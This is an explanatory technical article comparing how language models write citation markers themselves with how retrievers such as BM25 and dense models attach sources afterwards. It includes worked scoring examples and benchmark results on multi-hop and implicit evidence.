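# Retrieval-based and generation-based citation for language model answers: when each works better and whether combining them helps

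## What a citation must do, and two ways to produce one

A citation in a language model's answer is a marker, usually a bracketed number, that links a statement to a document where a reader can check it. A system can produce these markers in two main ways. In generation-based citation, the model writes the markers as it writes the answer. In retrieval-based citation, a search method takes the finished answer, ranks the available documents by how well they match it, and cites the top ones. Neither method is always better, and they tend to miss different documents, so researchers have tried adding their scores together.

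Both methods usually work inside a setup called retrieval-augmented generation. A user asks a question, a search engine fetches some passages, and the system numbers them and adds them to the model's prompt. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used a typical prompt with three to five 100-word passages, two worked examples, the question, and an instruction to cite passages by number. The passages give the model facts that its training may have missed, but the model can misread them, or ignore them and answer from what it learned in training. Such an answer reads as smoothly as one that uses the passages correctly, so readers have to open the sources to decide whether to believe it.

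The sources that language models cite often don't support the claims they are cited for. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write researched reports with web citations, then fetched the cited pages. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Another model did the grading, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented.

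Readers seldom check references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. The rates of hovering over and clicking on references stayed below 25% on every system, yet satisfaction was high. Twelve students is a tiny sample, and mouse movements are a rough proxy for attention, but the result fits the common-sense view that people check only when checking is easy. Citing short spans of text instead of whole documents makes it easier, and *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) cut the effort of fact-checking by more than half this way. Replacing the source with a model's own explanation works less well. In the user study *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants who got such explanations worked fast but were less likely to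 detect errors.

### Supporting a statement and reporting what the model used

So far "citation" has meant a source that backs up a statement. The standard test for this comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*: a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". A source can pass this test even if it is wrong about the world. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this role corroborative. Whether a source corroborates a statement depends only on the source and the statement, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had written it.

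A citation's other job is to show what the model drew on, which Worledge and colleagues call contributive. They had in mind training data, where a document contributes to an answer if the model would have behaved differently without it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to documents in the prompt. It tests a document's contribution by deleting it and measuring how far the probability of the original answer falls, which takes much less compute because the model doesn't have to be retrained.

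A source can do one of these jobs without the other. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, the passage contributed to the statement but does not support it. If the model already knows a fact from training, deleting the passage that contains it changes little, even though the passage supports the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes this as masking, meaning that knowledge in the model's weights hides the effect of the text in front of it. A faithful citation points to a source that supports the statement and that the model used in producing it. Support is enough for a reader who only wants to check an answer, but a developer trying to find out why the answer went wrong needs a contributive citation.

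### Writing the marker or searching for it

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) distinguish citation methods mainly by timing. In generation-based citation, also called self-citation, the language model writes the answer and its citation markers in one pass. Because the model writes from left to right, it can base each marker on the question, the documents and the text it has already written, but not on the sentences that follow. Each marker adds only a few characters to the output, so the method requires almost no extra computation.

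Post-hoc citation attaches markers after the answer is complete. Retrieval-based citation is the post-hoc method that needs the least computation. It searches the documents using the answer, usually joined to the question, as the query. The search may use BM25, which ranks texts by the query words they share and gives rare words more weight, or a dense retriever, which turns texts into vectors and ranks sources by how close their vectors are to the query's. A system may also search before answering to find documents for the model to read, but only the search after the answer makes the citation retrieval-based. Other post-hoc methods use a second model call to read the answer next to the documents and assign the citations. Still others, which *C²-Cite* (2026) describes, trace sources through a model's internal computations, such as its attention patterns. In attribution-first methods like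 that of Slobodkin and colleagues, the model picks out the supporting passages before it writes, then writes each sentence from the ones it picked.

Both approaches existed by 2022. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) set a task in which a system must return an answer and a pointer to a paragraph that supports it. In one of the paper's designs, a model wrote the answer and a Wikipedia address together. In another, a model answered from memory, and the question and answer then became the query for BM25 or a dense retriever. A year later, Gao and colleagues built ALCE, a benchmark for longer answers in which each sentence can have several citations. They also included a post-hoc method, which added citations to answers from a model that had seen no documents. A difference in performance between that system and one that read the passages and cited them could therefore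 come from the citing or from the reading, and later experiments had to separate the two.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2026) reviews 134 papers and sorts them by when the evidence comes in. Among approaches that use outside evidence, it classes 58% as post-retrieval (the system fetches documents before the model writes), 20% as in-context (the user supplies the documents), 18% as post-generation (the system searches after the model answers) and 4% as in-generation (the model decides to search while writing). The 58% is not the share of generation-based citation, because the classes don't depend on whether the model writes the citation markers itself. ContextCite, for instance, counts as in-context, although it scores documents by removing them and doesn't ask the model for markers.

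### An example: the coup in Kinshasa

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives an example that shows most of what can go right and wrong with a citation. The question is when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. In the prompt, document 2 identifies Kinshasa as the capital, document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004, and document 3 is a distractor about Congo's history. The right answer is "28 March 2004", and the complete evidence for it is documents 2 and 4.

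Document 4 is explicit evidence because it contains the answer word for word. Document 2 is implicit evidence because the answer depends on it, but the date doesn't appear in it. Only the wording matters, so a report that dated the coup to "the last Sunday of March 2004" would also be implicit evidence, even though it gives the same day. This distinction matters for retrieval-based citation because a search for "28 March 2004" can match text in document 4 but not in document 2. Bohnet and colleagues' best post-hoc system picked the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer string, so it could have cited document 4 but never document 2. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *GenProve* that models, too, are good at surface-level quotation but much worse at pointing to sources from which a statement has to be inferred.

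The coup question requires multi-hop reasoning, which chains facts from several sources. Here the facts are that the capital is Kinshasa and that Kinshasa had a coup on that date. The source at the end of the chain, which contains the answer, is hop 0, and the one before it is hop -1. If the question had named Kinshasa, document 4 would have been enough, and the reasoning would have been single-source. Intersection reasoning combines facts into a new one that no source contains. Suppose the question were how long after independence the coup took place. One document would give the date of independence, 30 June 1960, and another the date of the coup, but neither would contain the answer, nearly 44 years. Intersection evidence is therefore normally implicit. Single-source evidence can be implicit too, for example when a passage establishes that the answer to a question is just "yes".

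Many readers already know that Kinshasa is the capital, so they may not need document 2. Rashkin and colleagues accept that several sources can jointly support a statement through multi-hop reasoning, but they note that judgements of support depend on background knowledge, which varies from person to person. Buchmann and Gurevych are stricter and say the model should cite every relevant document, even for facts it could state without them. This rule gives a benchmark a fixed target, but it penalizes some citations that a well-informed reader would accept.

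They also separate two kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks combined. If the model answers "28 March 2004" and cites documents 3 and 4, the answer is right but the evidence is incomplete, which is a citation failure. If it answers "1960", no combination of the documents supports the answer, so better citations could not have helped, and this is a response failure. A benchmark that mixes the two will rate a model as poor at citing when its actual problem is answering the question.

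### Counting right and wrong citations

When somebody has labelled the needed sources in advance, scoring is simple arithmetic. Precision is the share of the cited sources that the answer needs. Recall is the share of the needed sources that the system cited. Take the model that cites documents 3 and 4:

- Precision: one of its two citations is needed, so 1/2.
- Recall: it cited one of the two needed documents, so 1/2.

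A system could get perfect recall by citing everything in the prompt. Recall at k prevents this by counting only the first k citations. If a method ranks the documents 4, 3, 2, and the correct ones are document 2 and one of the other two, its recall at 2 is 1/2 and its recall at 3 is 2/2.

Buchmann and Gurevych add filtered recall, which is recall at k computed only on the questions the model answered correctly. If a model gets the coup question right with a recall of 1/2 and another question wrong with a recall of 0, its average recall is 1/4, but its filtered recall is 1/2. Comparing models on filtered recall requires caution, because each model is scored on a different set of questions.

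Many datasets have no labels for the needed sources, so for these researchers use a support judge, a model that classifies whether a statement's cited sources support it. Gao and colleagues define citation recall and precision with such a judge. A statement has a recall of 1 if the judge accepts all its cited passages taken together, and 0 otherwise. A strict judge would reject documents 3 and 4 because nothing in them connects Kinshasa with the capital, so the model that cites them gets a recall of 0 instead of the 1/2 it got from the labels. For precision, a citation counts as irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it. If the judge rejects the whole set, every citation in it scores 0.

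These definitions give an awkward result when the judge is less strict. The table applies them to the coup example with two imaginary judges, one that relies only on the cited text and one that also uses prior knowledge that Kinshasa is the capital.

| Documents cited | Labels: recall, precision | Strict judge: recall, precision | Judge who knows the capital: recall, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
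| 4 | 1/2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1/2 |
| 2 and 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1/2 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1, 2/3 | 1, 2/3 | 1, 1/3 |

The knowing judge gives full marks for citing document 4 alone and deducts marks for adding document 2, even though the labels require document 2 as implicit evidence. A comparison that uses such a judge will favour whichever method cites only explicit evidence.

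How far to trust a real judge depends on whether it is used to compare systems or to score individual answers. Bohnet and colleagues checked their judge against human raters, five to an answer. Across systems, the judge's scores and the human scores correlated at 0.96, so the judge was a good guide to which system cited better. On individual questions, agreement was much lower and varied a lot from system to system. Buchmann and Gurevych point to earlier work in which judges' accuracy dropped to around 50% on complex evidence. For their own benchmark, they used only datasets where the needed documents were known in advance.

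## How each method scores a source

Every citation method ranks the documents and cites from the top. For BM25, dense retrievers and the citation markers that a model writes itself, the ranking arithmetic is simple enough that we can predict where it should fail before running an experiment.

### The BM25 formula

Stephen Robertson and colleagues introduced BM25 in 1994. It treats a text as a bag of words, so it counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. A document's score is a sum over the words of the query, and each word adds

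weight × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length in words, and A is the average length of all the documents. A word that the document lacks has f = 0 and adds nothing. The constants k₁ and b are usually set near 1.5 and 0.75, the values that Buchmann and Gurevych used. The weight, known as the inverse document frequency, is

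weight = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Among 20 documents, a word that occurs in only one weighs 2.64, a word in ten weighs 0.69, and a word in all of them weighs 0.02. This is how BM25 all but ignores words like "the". The + 1 inside the logarithm, which also appears in Apache Lucene's *Class BM25Similarity*, the documentation of a widely used search library, keeps the weight above zero. Without it, a word found in more than half of the documents would lower the score of any document that contained it.

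The constant k₁ limits how much repeating a word raises the score. With k₁ = 1.5, one occurrence in a document of average length counts as 1, two count as 1.43 and three as 1.67. The total stays below 2.5 however often the word occurs. The constant b corrects for length, because long documents contain more words by chance. It ranges from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). With b = 0.75, one occurrence counts as 1.29 in a document half the average length and as 0.69 in one twice the average.

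The factor (k₁ + 1) multiplies every score equally, so it can't change the ranking. *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020) includes it in the formula, while *BM25S* (Lù, 2024) omits it. Keeping it makes hand calculation easier, because one occurrence of a word in a document of average length then adds exactly that word's weight to the score.

People use these values of k₁ and b because they have worked in past experiments, not because any theory determines them. Lù tested several versions of BM25 on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks. With k₁ = 1.2, five variants of the formula averaged between 39.5 and 39.9 on a 100-point scale, so the choice of variant made little difference. The constants mattered more on some datasets. Changing k₁ from 1.5 to 0.9 and b from 0.75 to 0.4 raised the score from 56.9 to 62.9 on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, and from 48.1 to 63.8 on FEVER, a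 fact-checking dataset. Most citation experiments use the standard values, so they may understate what a tuned BM25 could achieve.

### BM25 on the coup question

Suppose the model has answered the question about the coup in the capital of the DR Congo with "28 March 2004". The system now searches 20 documents of average length, using the question and the answer together as the query. This example uses only four words of that query to keep the sum short, and the word counts in the table are invented.

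| Query word | Documents with the word | Weight | Times in document 2 | Times in document 3 | Times in document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coup | 1 | 2.64 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2004 | 1 | 2.64 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| capital | 4 | 1.54 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Congo | 10 | 0.69 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **2.23** | **2.53** | **5.28** |

Document 4, which reports the coup, gets 2.64 + 2.64 = 5.28. Document 2, which identifies Kinshasa as the capital, gets 1.54 + 0.69 = 2.23. Document 3, the distractor about Congo's history, mentions "Congo" twice and gets 1.54 + 1.43 × 0.69 = 2.53. A system that cites the top two documents would cite 4 and 3 and miss document 2.

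Document 3, the distractor, ranks second by a small margin that depends on details that have little to do with evidence. If document 2 were half the average length, it would score 2.88 and rank above document 3. Changing the constants to 0.9 and 0.4 would not reverse their order, since document 3 would score 2.45 and document 2 would score 2.23.

A deeper problem is that BM25 can't use the word "Kinshasa", which connects the two needed documents but appears in neither the question nor the answer. BM25 compares each document only with the query, so a word that documents 2 and 4 share adds nothing to their scores unless the query has it too. If the model had written "The coup in Kinshasa took place on 28 March 2004", and only documents 2 and 4 mentioned Kinshasa, that word would have a weight of 2.13 and raise document 2's score to 4.36, far above the distractor's. How well BM25 finds implicit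 evidence therefore depends partly on how much of its reasoning the model includes in the answer.

Software can calculate these scores differently, which can change a close result. Buchmann and Gurevych took their word statistics from training data rather than from the 20 documents in the prompt. "Congo" is common in the example because the documents came from a search about Congo. In a general collection it would be rare and weigh much more, which would widen document 3's lead because that lead comes entirely from its second "Congo". Buchmann and Gurevych also used the software package Rank-BM25. Its code (Hugging Face hosts a copy) gives very common words a quarter of the average weight when their weights would otherwise be negative.

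BM25 also depends on exact word forms, so without extra processing it treats "coup" and "coups" as unrelated words. The usual remedy is stemming, which cuts words down to a common stem. In Lù's tests, it raised the average score from 38.4 to 39.7. But stemming can't match "coup" with "putsch" or "soldiers tried to seize the presidential palace".

### Dense retrieval

Dense retrievers address this by comparing something closer to meaning than spelling is. A neural network turns the query and each document into lists of numbers, called vectors, that all have the same length. A document's score is the dot product of its vector and the query's, which multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. If the query's vector were (2, 1) and a document's were (1, 3), the score would be 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Real vectors have hundreds of positions, most of which have no meaning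 a person could name.

The network learns useful vectors from examples. Lin, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your DRAGON*, describe the retriever that Buchmann and Gurevych later used alongside BM25. In training, the network sees a query q, a relevant document d⁺ and some irrelevant documents d⁻, and adjusts its vectors to reduce

−ln( exp(s(q, d⁺)) / (exp(s(q, d⁺)) + Σ exp(s(q, d⁻))) )

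where s is the dot product. With a single irrelevant document, scores of 3 for the relevant one and 1 for the other give a loss of 0.13. If the scores were the other way round, the loss would be 2.13. After millions of such adjustments, texts that answer a query tend to lie close to it, even when they use other words.

Lin and colleagues trained Dragon on 28 million queries, half of them sentences from web passages and half questions written by a model. The relevance labels came from several existing retrievers, including one that matched words much as BM25 does, so Dragon should be somewhat sensitive to exact words. It is the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, and far smaller than the models whose answers it is supposed to find sources for.

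Dragon should recognize a report of soldiers storming the palace as a report of a coup. But it has to compress a whole passage into one vector, which may lose details such as the exact day. It also shares BM25's main limitation, because it encodes each document separately. Document 4 can't affect document 2's vector, so the link through Kinshasa is lost unless the network learned in training that Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo. It may well have learned that about such a famous city, but it can't have learned the equivalent fact about a town invented for a benchmark.

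### What to search with

The invented counts show how much the choice of query matters. When the query is the answer alone, "2004" gives document 4 a score of 2.64, but documents 2 and 3 both score 0, so the search can't rank one above the other. When the query is the question alone, document 4 scores 2.64, document 3 scores 2.53 and document 2 scores 2.23. Document 3, the distractor, would rank first at 2.70 if it contained "Congo" a third time.

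So document 2 can be found only through the question, but the question's words also match the distractors, because in retrieval-augmented generation the documents in the prompt usually came from a search on the question. Buchmann and Gurevych joined the question to the answer, and they argue that this gives the answer somewhat less weight and helps with documents earlier in the chain.

In the first set of tests, the query contained the dataset's correct answer, regardless of what any model had written. A working system has only the model's answer. If the model wrongly answers "1960", a search will look for documents about 1960 and probably return one on Congo's independence, which would make the wrong answer look well sourced.

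In longer answers, a sentence such as "It failed within a day" gives a search almost nothing to match, and a sentence that makes two claims may return documents for only one of them. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, studied this problem in academic papers, where one sentence often mixes the cited finding with the writer's own comments. Before searching for evidence, they had a model cut each sentence down to what the cited paper should support, rewrite it from that paper's point of view and state its claims explicitly. Across 18 classifiers that judged whether the citations were accurate, their system beat the earlier approach by 10% to 12% on average. Some of that gain may come from the search itself, because they also replaced BM25 with a language model. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge retrieval in general by a poor result from one kind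 of query.

### Scoring the markers a model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The marker for document 4 might take three tokens: an opening bracket, the digit 4 and a closing bracket. Buchmann and Gurevych score the citation by the geometric mean of these probabilities, which for a marker c of m tokens is

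score = (p(c₁) × p(c₂) × … × p(cₘ))^(1/m)

If the three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, their product is 0.72, and the cube root of that is 0.90.

Taking the root keeps longer markers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. Some models need four tokens for document 14 because they write the two digits separately. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the plain product would be 0.73 for three tokens and 0.66 for four, although the model was equally sure at each step. The geometric mean is 0.9 in both cases.

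This score averages the probabilities of the opening bracket, the digit and the closing bracket, but only the digit's probability reflects the choice of document. The opening bracket's probability mostly depends on whether a citation belongs at this point at all, and the closing bracket is nearly certain once the number is there. If the digit's probability drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the score falls only from 0.90 to 0.65, so it should not be read as the probability that the citation is right.

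Any document that the model doesn't cite scores 0, even if the model nearly cited it. For example, if the model gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.55 and 2 a probability of 0.45, and then writes 4, document 2 scores 0 unless the model adds a second marker for it. That is the same score an irrelevant document gets. BM25, by contrast, gives at least some credit to every document that shares a word with the query.

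Another method ranks citations without probabilities, by taking them in the order the model wrote them. Buchmann and Gurevych do this when they compute recall at k. The order might reflect the model's confidence, but it might also follow the chain of reasoning or the document numbering. The examples of correct format in their prompts list the documents in ascending order, which may encourage the model to follow the numbering. This should have little effect in their main tests, because they set k to one more than the number of documents needed. The order then affects the result only if the model writes at least two more citations than needed.

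A language model ought to do better at connecting documents. He and colleagues compare it with BM25 and with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the claim and one candidate together and scores the pair. A cross-encoder can match a claim to a source that words it differently, but it still scores each candidate separately. A language model reads all the candidates together, so it can connect documents 2 and 4, which both concern Kinshasa. It presumably had to make this connection to answer the question, unless it had learned the date in training.

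A model that makes the connection may still fail to cite it. It has to copy the right number in the right format, and *C²-Cite* identifies this dependence on following the prompt's format as a weakness. The model also determines how many documents it cites. After the marker for document 4, the answer already looks complete, and nothing forces the model to cite the document about the capital as well, especially if it could name the capital without it. A search with a cut-off of two always returns a second document, whether or not that document is relevant.

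### What each method requires

The methods also differ in what they need from the system around them. The table includes a second model call for comparison.

| Method | Extra work after the answer | Needs token probabilities | Same result every time | Works with closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers, ranked by order | None | No | Not if the model samples at random | Yes |
| Markers, scored by probability | Almost none | Yes | Not if the model samples at random | Only if the provider returns the probabilities |
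| BM25 | Word counting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dense retriever | A small network encodes the query, and any new documents | No | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes |
| Second model call | At least one more call to a large model | No | Not if the model samples at random | Yes |

BM25 needs no training. Lù's version searched whole collections at 12 to 1,196 queries per second on freely available hardware, depending on the collection, and ranking 20 documents takes far less work. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran BM25 on an ordinary processor, while the language models it compared with BM25 needed a graphics processor and varied in accuracy from one model to the next. The paper also warns that matching words cannot distinguish a source that supports a claim from one that contradicts it.

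A dense retriever takes somewhat more compute. In a fixed collection, a system can encode the documents once and store the vectors, so each new query needs only one pass through the network. If the documents are newly fetched from the web or uploaded by a user, the system has to encode them as well. Encoding 20 short passages with a network of Dragon's size still takes little compute compared with writing the answer.

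BM25 gives the same result every time, which is useful for debugging and audits, but this holds only for identical software. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes a citation checker that used BM25 with the same constants as above, k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75. Its training code split texts into unaccented Latin letters and digits, while its released code also kept individual Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. The two versions can therefore rank the same paragraphs differently when a text contains such characters.

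The main obstacle for people who use closed models, which run only on the provider's servers, is access to probabilities. A closed model can write markers, and anyone can run BM25 on its answers, but some providers return only the text. Buchmann and Gurevych tested the markers of two closed models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, but combined scores only for open Llama and Qwen models. They also combined scores from the model's attention, which closed models don't expose. Someone with a closed model could use the order of the markers instead, but would lose any measure of the model's confidence.

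### Predictions for the experiments

Word matching should do worse when the needed documents share fewer words with the query. Buchmann and Gurevych measured this overlap in their benchmark, CiteControl, which draws on four datasets. RepliQA has answers quoted from a single paragraph, BoolQ-M has yes/no questions, MuSiQue has questions that need two to four Wikipedia paragraphs, and NeoQA has questions about invented news. The table gives the average share of the answer's words, and of the question's words, that occur in each kind of document.

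| Dataset | Document | Answer's words found | Question's words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | needed | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| | distractor | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| BoolQ-M | needed | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| | distractor | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| MuSiQue | hop 0 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| | hop -1 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| | hop -2 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| | hop -3 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| | distractor | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| NeoQA, two hops | hop 0 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
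| | hop -1 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| | distractor | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| NeoQA, time spans | needed | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| | distractor | 0.14 | 0.54 |

On yes/no questions, a BM25 search with the answer alone would be close to guessing, since "yes" is no more likely to occur in the right paragraph than in a wrong one. Adding the question to the search should recover some of the lost accuracy. The question's words separate needed documents from distractors about as well on BoolQ-M as on RepliQA, so if BM25 scores lower on BoolQ-M, the difference roughly measures how much the answer's words helped on RepliQA. Dragon's score should drop less, because it was trained to match questions with paragraphs that answer them.

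The table suggests that on MuSiQue, BM25 will find hop 0 but often miss the earlier documents, because the words of the question and the answer are about as common in distractors as in those documents. However, the shares in the table count every word equally, while BM25 gives rare words more weight. A multi-hop question usually includes the name of the thing at the start of the chain, as the coup question includes the DR Congo. If that name is rare, the first document may be easier to find than those in the middle, which share no name with the question or the answer. BM25 should also do better at hop -1 on NeoQA than on MuSiQue, because on NeoQA the needed article contains a larger share of the question's words than the distractors do (0.71 against 0.50).

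A language model that can follow the format should do about equally well on RepliQA and BoolQ-M, since it doesn't need the answer's words to appear in the source. If its citations get worse on yes/no questions, it is relying on matching words more than it needs to. On multi-hop questions, its recall should also fall at the earlier hops. A search that returns a fixed number of documents errs by citing distractors, while a model that stops when the answer looks complete should mostly err by citing too few sources.

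## Controlled tests with known evidence

CiteControl, the benchmark behind the word-overlap figures above, tests these predictions directly. Buchmann and Gurevych gave models and two retrievers the same documents, knowing in advance which ones each answer needed. They first released results in October 2025 and later added GPT-5.2. The best models cited much more of the evidence than either retriever, while the weakest cited less. But even GPT-5.2 often omitted some of the evidence on questions that chain several facts.

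### Datasets and scoring

Every question comes with about 20 documents. A few are needed to answer it, and the rest are distractors. The datasets differ in how the answer relates to the needed documents and in how hard the distractors are to rule out.

- **RepliQA** has 2,087 test questions whose answers appear word for word in one paragraph. Most distractors come from the same document as that paragraph, so they share its topic.
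- **BoolQ-M** has 2,173 yes/no questions. Buchmann and Gurevych made it from an older dataset, BoolQ, by having a language model replace the real people, places and things with fictional ones. The distractors are random paragraphs that belong to other questions.
- **MuSiQue** has 2,417 questions that chain two to four facts from Wikipedia. One asks when the institute that owned *The Collegian* was founded, so one paragraph has to identify the institute and another has to give the date.
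- **NeoQA** has 1,157 questions about invented news, each with six answer options. Some chain two facts, and others ask how much time passed between two events. The distractors are articles from the same storyline.

The 18 models come from five families (Mistral, Llama, Phi, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT). The open ones range from 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three worked examples and instructions to answer briefly, without an explanation, and to add document numbers in square brackets. For RepliQA and BoolQ-M, the instructions referred to "the paragraph" that verifies the answer, which showed that only one was needed. For MuSiQue, they referred to all the paragraphs needed. The search queries for BM25 and Dragon contained the question and the correct answer.

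Filtered recall counts only the questions a model answered correctly. On BoolQ-M and NeoQA, the answer had to match the correct one exactly. On RepliQA and MuSiQue, it had to score above 0.7 on token F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that occur in the correct answer and the share of the correct answer's words that occur in the model's. The correct answer to the coup question is "28 March 2004", so "March 2004" would score 0.8 and pass, while "29 March 2004" would score 0.67 and fail. Some correct answers also fail because they are wordy. For example, "The coup took place on 28 March 2004" would score 0.6 at most. That may be one reason why GPT-5.2 passed on only 82.8% of the RepliQA questions.

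Because k is one more than the number of needed documents, a model can make one mistake without losing credit. This helps retrievers more, because they always return k documents.

| Method | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 98.5 | 68.3 | 48.7 | 70.8 |
| Dragon | 99.4 | 100 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
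| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

The models' scores are filtered recall in percent, and the retrievers' scores cover all questions. Picking documents at random would score 10 on the first two datasets and 15 to 25 on multi-hop questions, depending on chain length.

On the two single-source datasets, every model with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 95. Llama-3.2-1B scored 41.4 and 44.6, mostly because it cited the wrong paragraph. Among the larger models, size did not reliably predict citation quality. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.3-70B scored 49.1, lower than the 8-billion-parameter Llama in the table, while Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 75.4.

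Filtering out the questions a model answered wrong raises recall on the harder questions. On MuSiQue, recall rises from 62.5 to 76.1 for Qwen3-32B and from 80.2 to 87.0 for GPT-5.2. These numbers imply a recall of about 46 for Qwen3-32B and 65 for GPT-5.2 on the questions they got wrong, so models that miss the answer tend to miss the evidence too. Without the filter, much of the missed evidence would be mistaken for poor citing. But filtering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's recall on NeoQA by 2 points.

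### Implicit evidence

Most models scored close to 100 on BoolQ-M, where the evidence for yes/no answers is implicit, about the same as on RepliQA. BM25's score dropped by 30 points. The next table may explain the drop. It takes the earlier word-overlap figures and subtracts the distractors' share from the needed documents' share. A value near zero means that word overlap gives BM25 little help in distinguishing needed documents from distractors.

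| Dataset | Needed document | Lead on the answer's words | Lead on the question's words | BM25's recall on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | the only one | 0.82 | 0.44 | 98.5 |
| BoolQ-M | the only one | 0.01 | 0.45 | 68.3 |
| MuSiQue | hop 0 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 48.7 |
| | hop -1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | |
| | hop -2 | -0.02 | -0.03 | |
| | hop -3 | -0.03 | -0.07 | |
| NeoQA, two hops | hop 0 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 70.8 (all of NeoQA) |
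| | hop -1 | 0.05 | 0.21 | |
| NeoQA, time spans | both | 0.03 | 0.13 | |

As predicted, BM25 does worst where shared words identify few of the needed documents. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* reports a similar dependence on shared words in research papers.

Retrieval can handle implicit evidence. Dragon is also a retriever, and it scored 100 on BoolQ-M with the same queries, so the weakness comes from word matching.

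Even for word matching, 68.3 is surprisingly low. A question about an invented person should share that person's name with only one of the 20 paragraphs, and BM25 had two chances to find it. The way the software handles names may be the problem. BoolQ's questions are in lower case (the example in the prompt is "is axl rose the new lead singer of acdc"), so a search that doesn't also lower-case the paragraphs will fail to match "axl" with "Axl". By default, the BM25 software that Buchmann and Gurevych used also gives zero weight to any word missing from its word statistics, and many of the invented names probably don't occur in the training data behind those statistics. If either problem affected their runs, some of the 30-point drop comes from settings that a user could fix.

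BoolQ-M is also easy for any method that can recognize a topic, because its distractors are about unrelated subjects. A near-perfect score therefore doesn't prove that models can find implicit evidence among similar documents. NeoQA's time-span questions are a better test, because the distractors cover the same storyline and the answer, such as "28 days", appears in neither of the needed articles. Most models still had higher recall on these questions than on NeoQA's two-hop questions, where one of the two needed articles contains the answer, so implicit evidence alone doesn't explain their errors.

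### Earlier links in the chain

Models do have trouble citing documents several steps away from the answer. On MuSiQue and on NeoQA's two-hop questions, their recall was highest at hop 0 and dropped sharply for the documents before it. In the coup example, a model with this pattern would cite document 4 and leave out document 2. The omission is easy to overlook because the cited document contains the date.

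BM25 and Dragon, by contrast, both found hop -3 more often than hop -2, which fits the earlier prediction that the start of a chain is easier to find than its middle. Buchmann and Gurevych attribute this to the query including the question's words. Their overlap figures don't quite support that explanation, since hop -3 paragraphs contain a smaller share of the question's words than hop -2 paragraphs (0.36 against 0.40). A rare name such as "Collegian" could still explain why hop -3 was found more often.

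Part of the rise may come from the number of citations a retriever gets. Only four-hop questions have a hop -3, and a retriever gets five citations on those. The average for hop -2 also includes three-hop questions, where it gets four. The extra citation gives it another chance to hit the right paragraph, while models that stop early don't benefit.

Whatever the cause, the methods miss different documents. Models find hop 0 more reliably, while including the question in the query helps retrievers find documents further back. Because of this difference, Buchmann and Gurevych tried combining the methods' scores.

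### When one source contains the answer

NeoQA is the only one of the four datasets that includes questions both with and without explicit evidence. Most models did better on its time-span questions than on its two-hop questions. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that this is because an explicit source can draw citations away from an implicit one. When no document contains the answer, no single document stands out, so the model has to consider every document it used.

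The pattern fits this account, but another explanation is also plausible. A time-span question describes both events, so it is clear from the question alone that answering it takes two dates and probably two articles, whereas a two-hop question doesn't state its middle step. Models may do better on time spans because the question makes both documents look necessary, whether or not the answer appears in one of them. Word overlap doesn't clearly favour either account. The lead on the question's words is 0.13 for time-span articles and 0.21 at hop -1, so the hop -1 article should, if anything, be easier to find by word matching.

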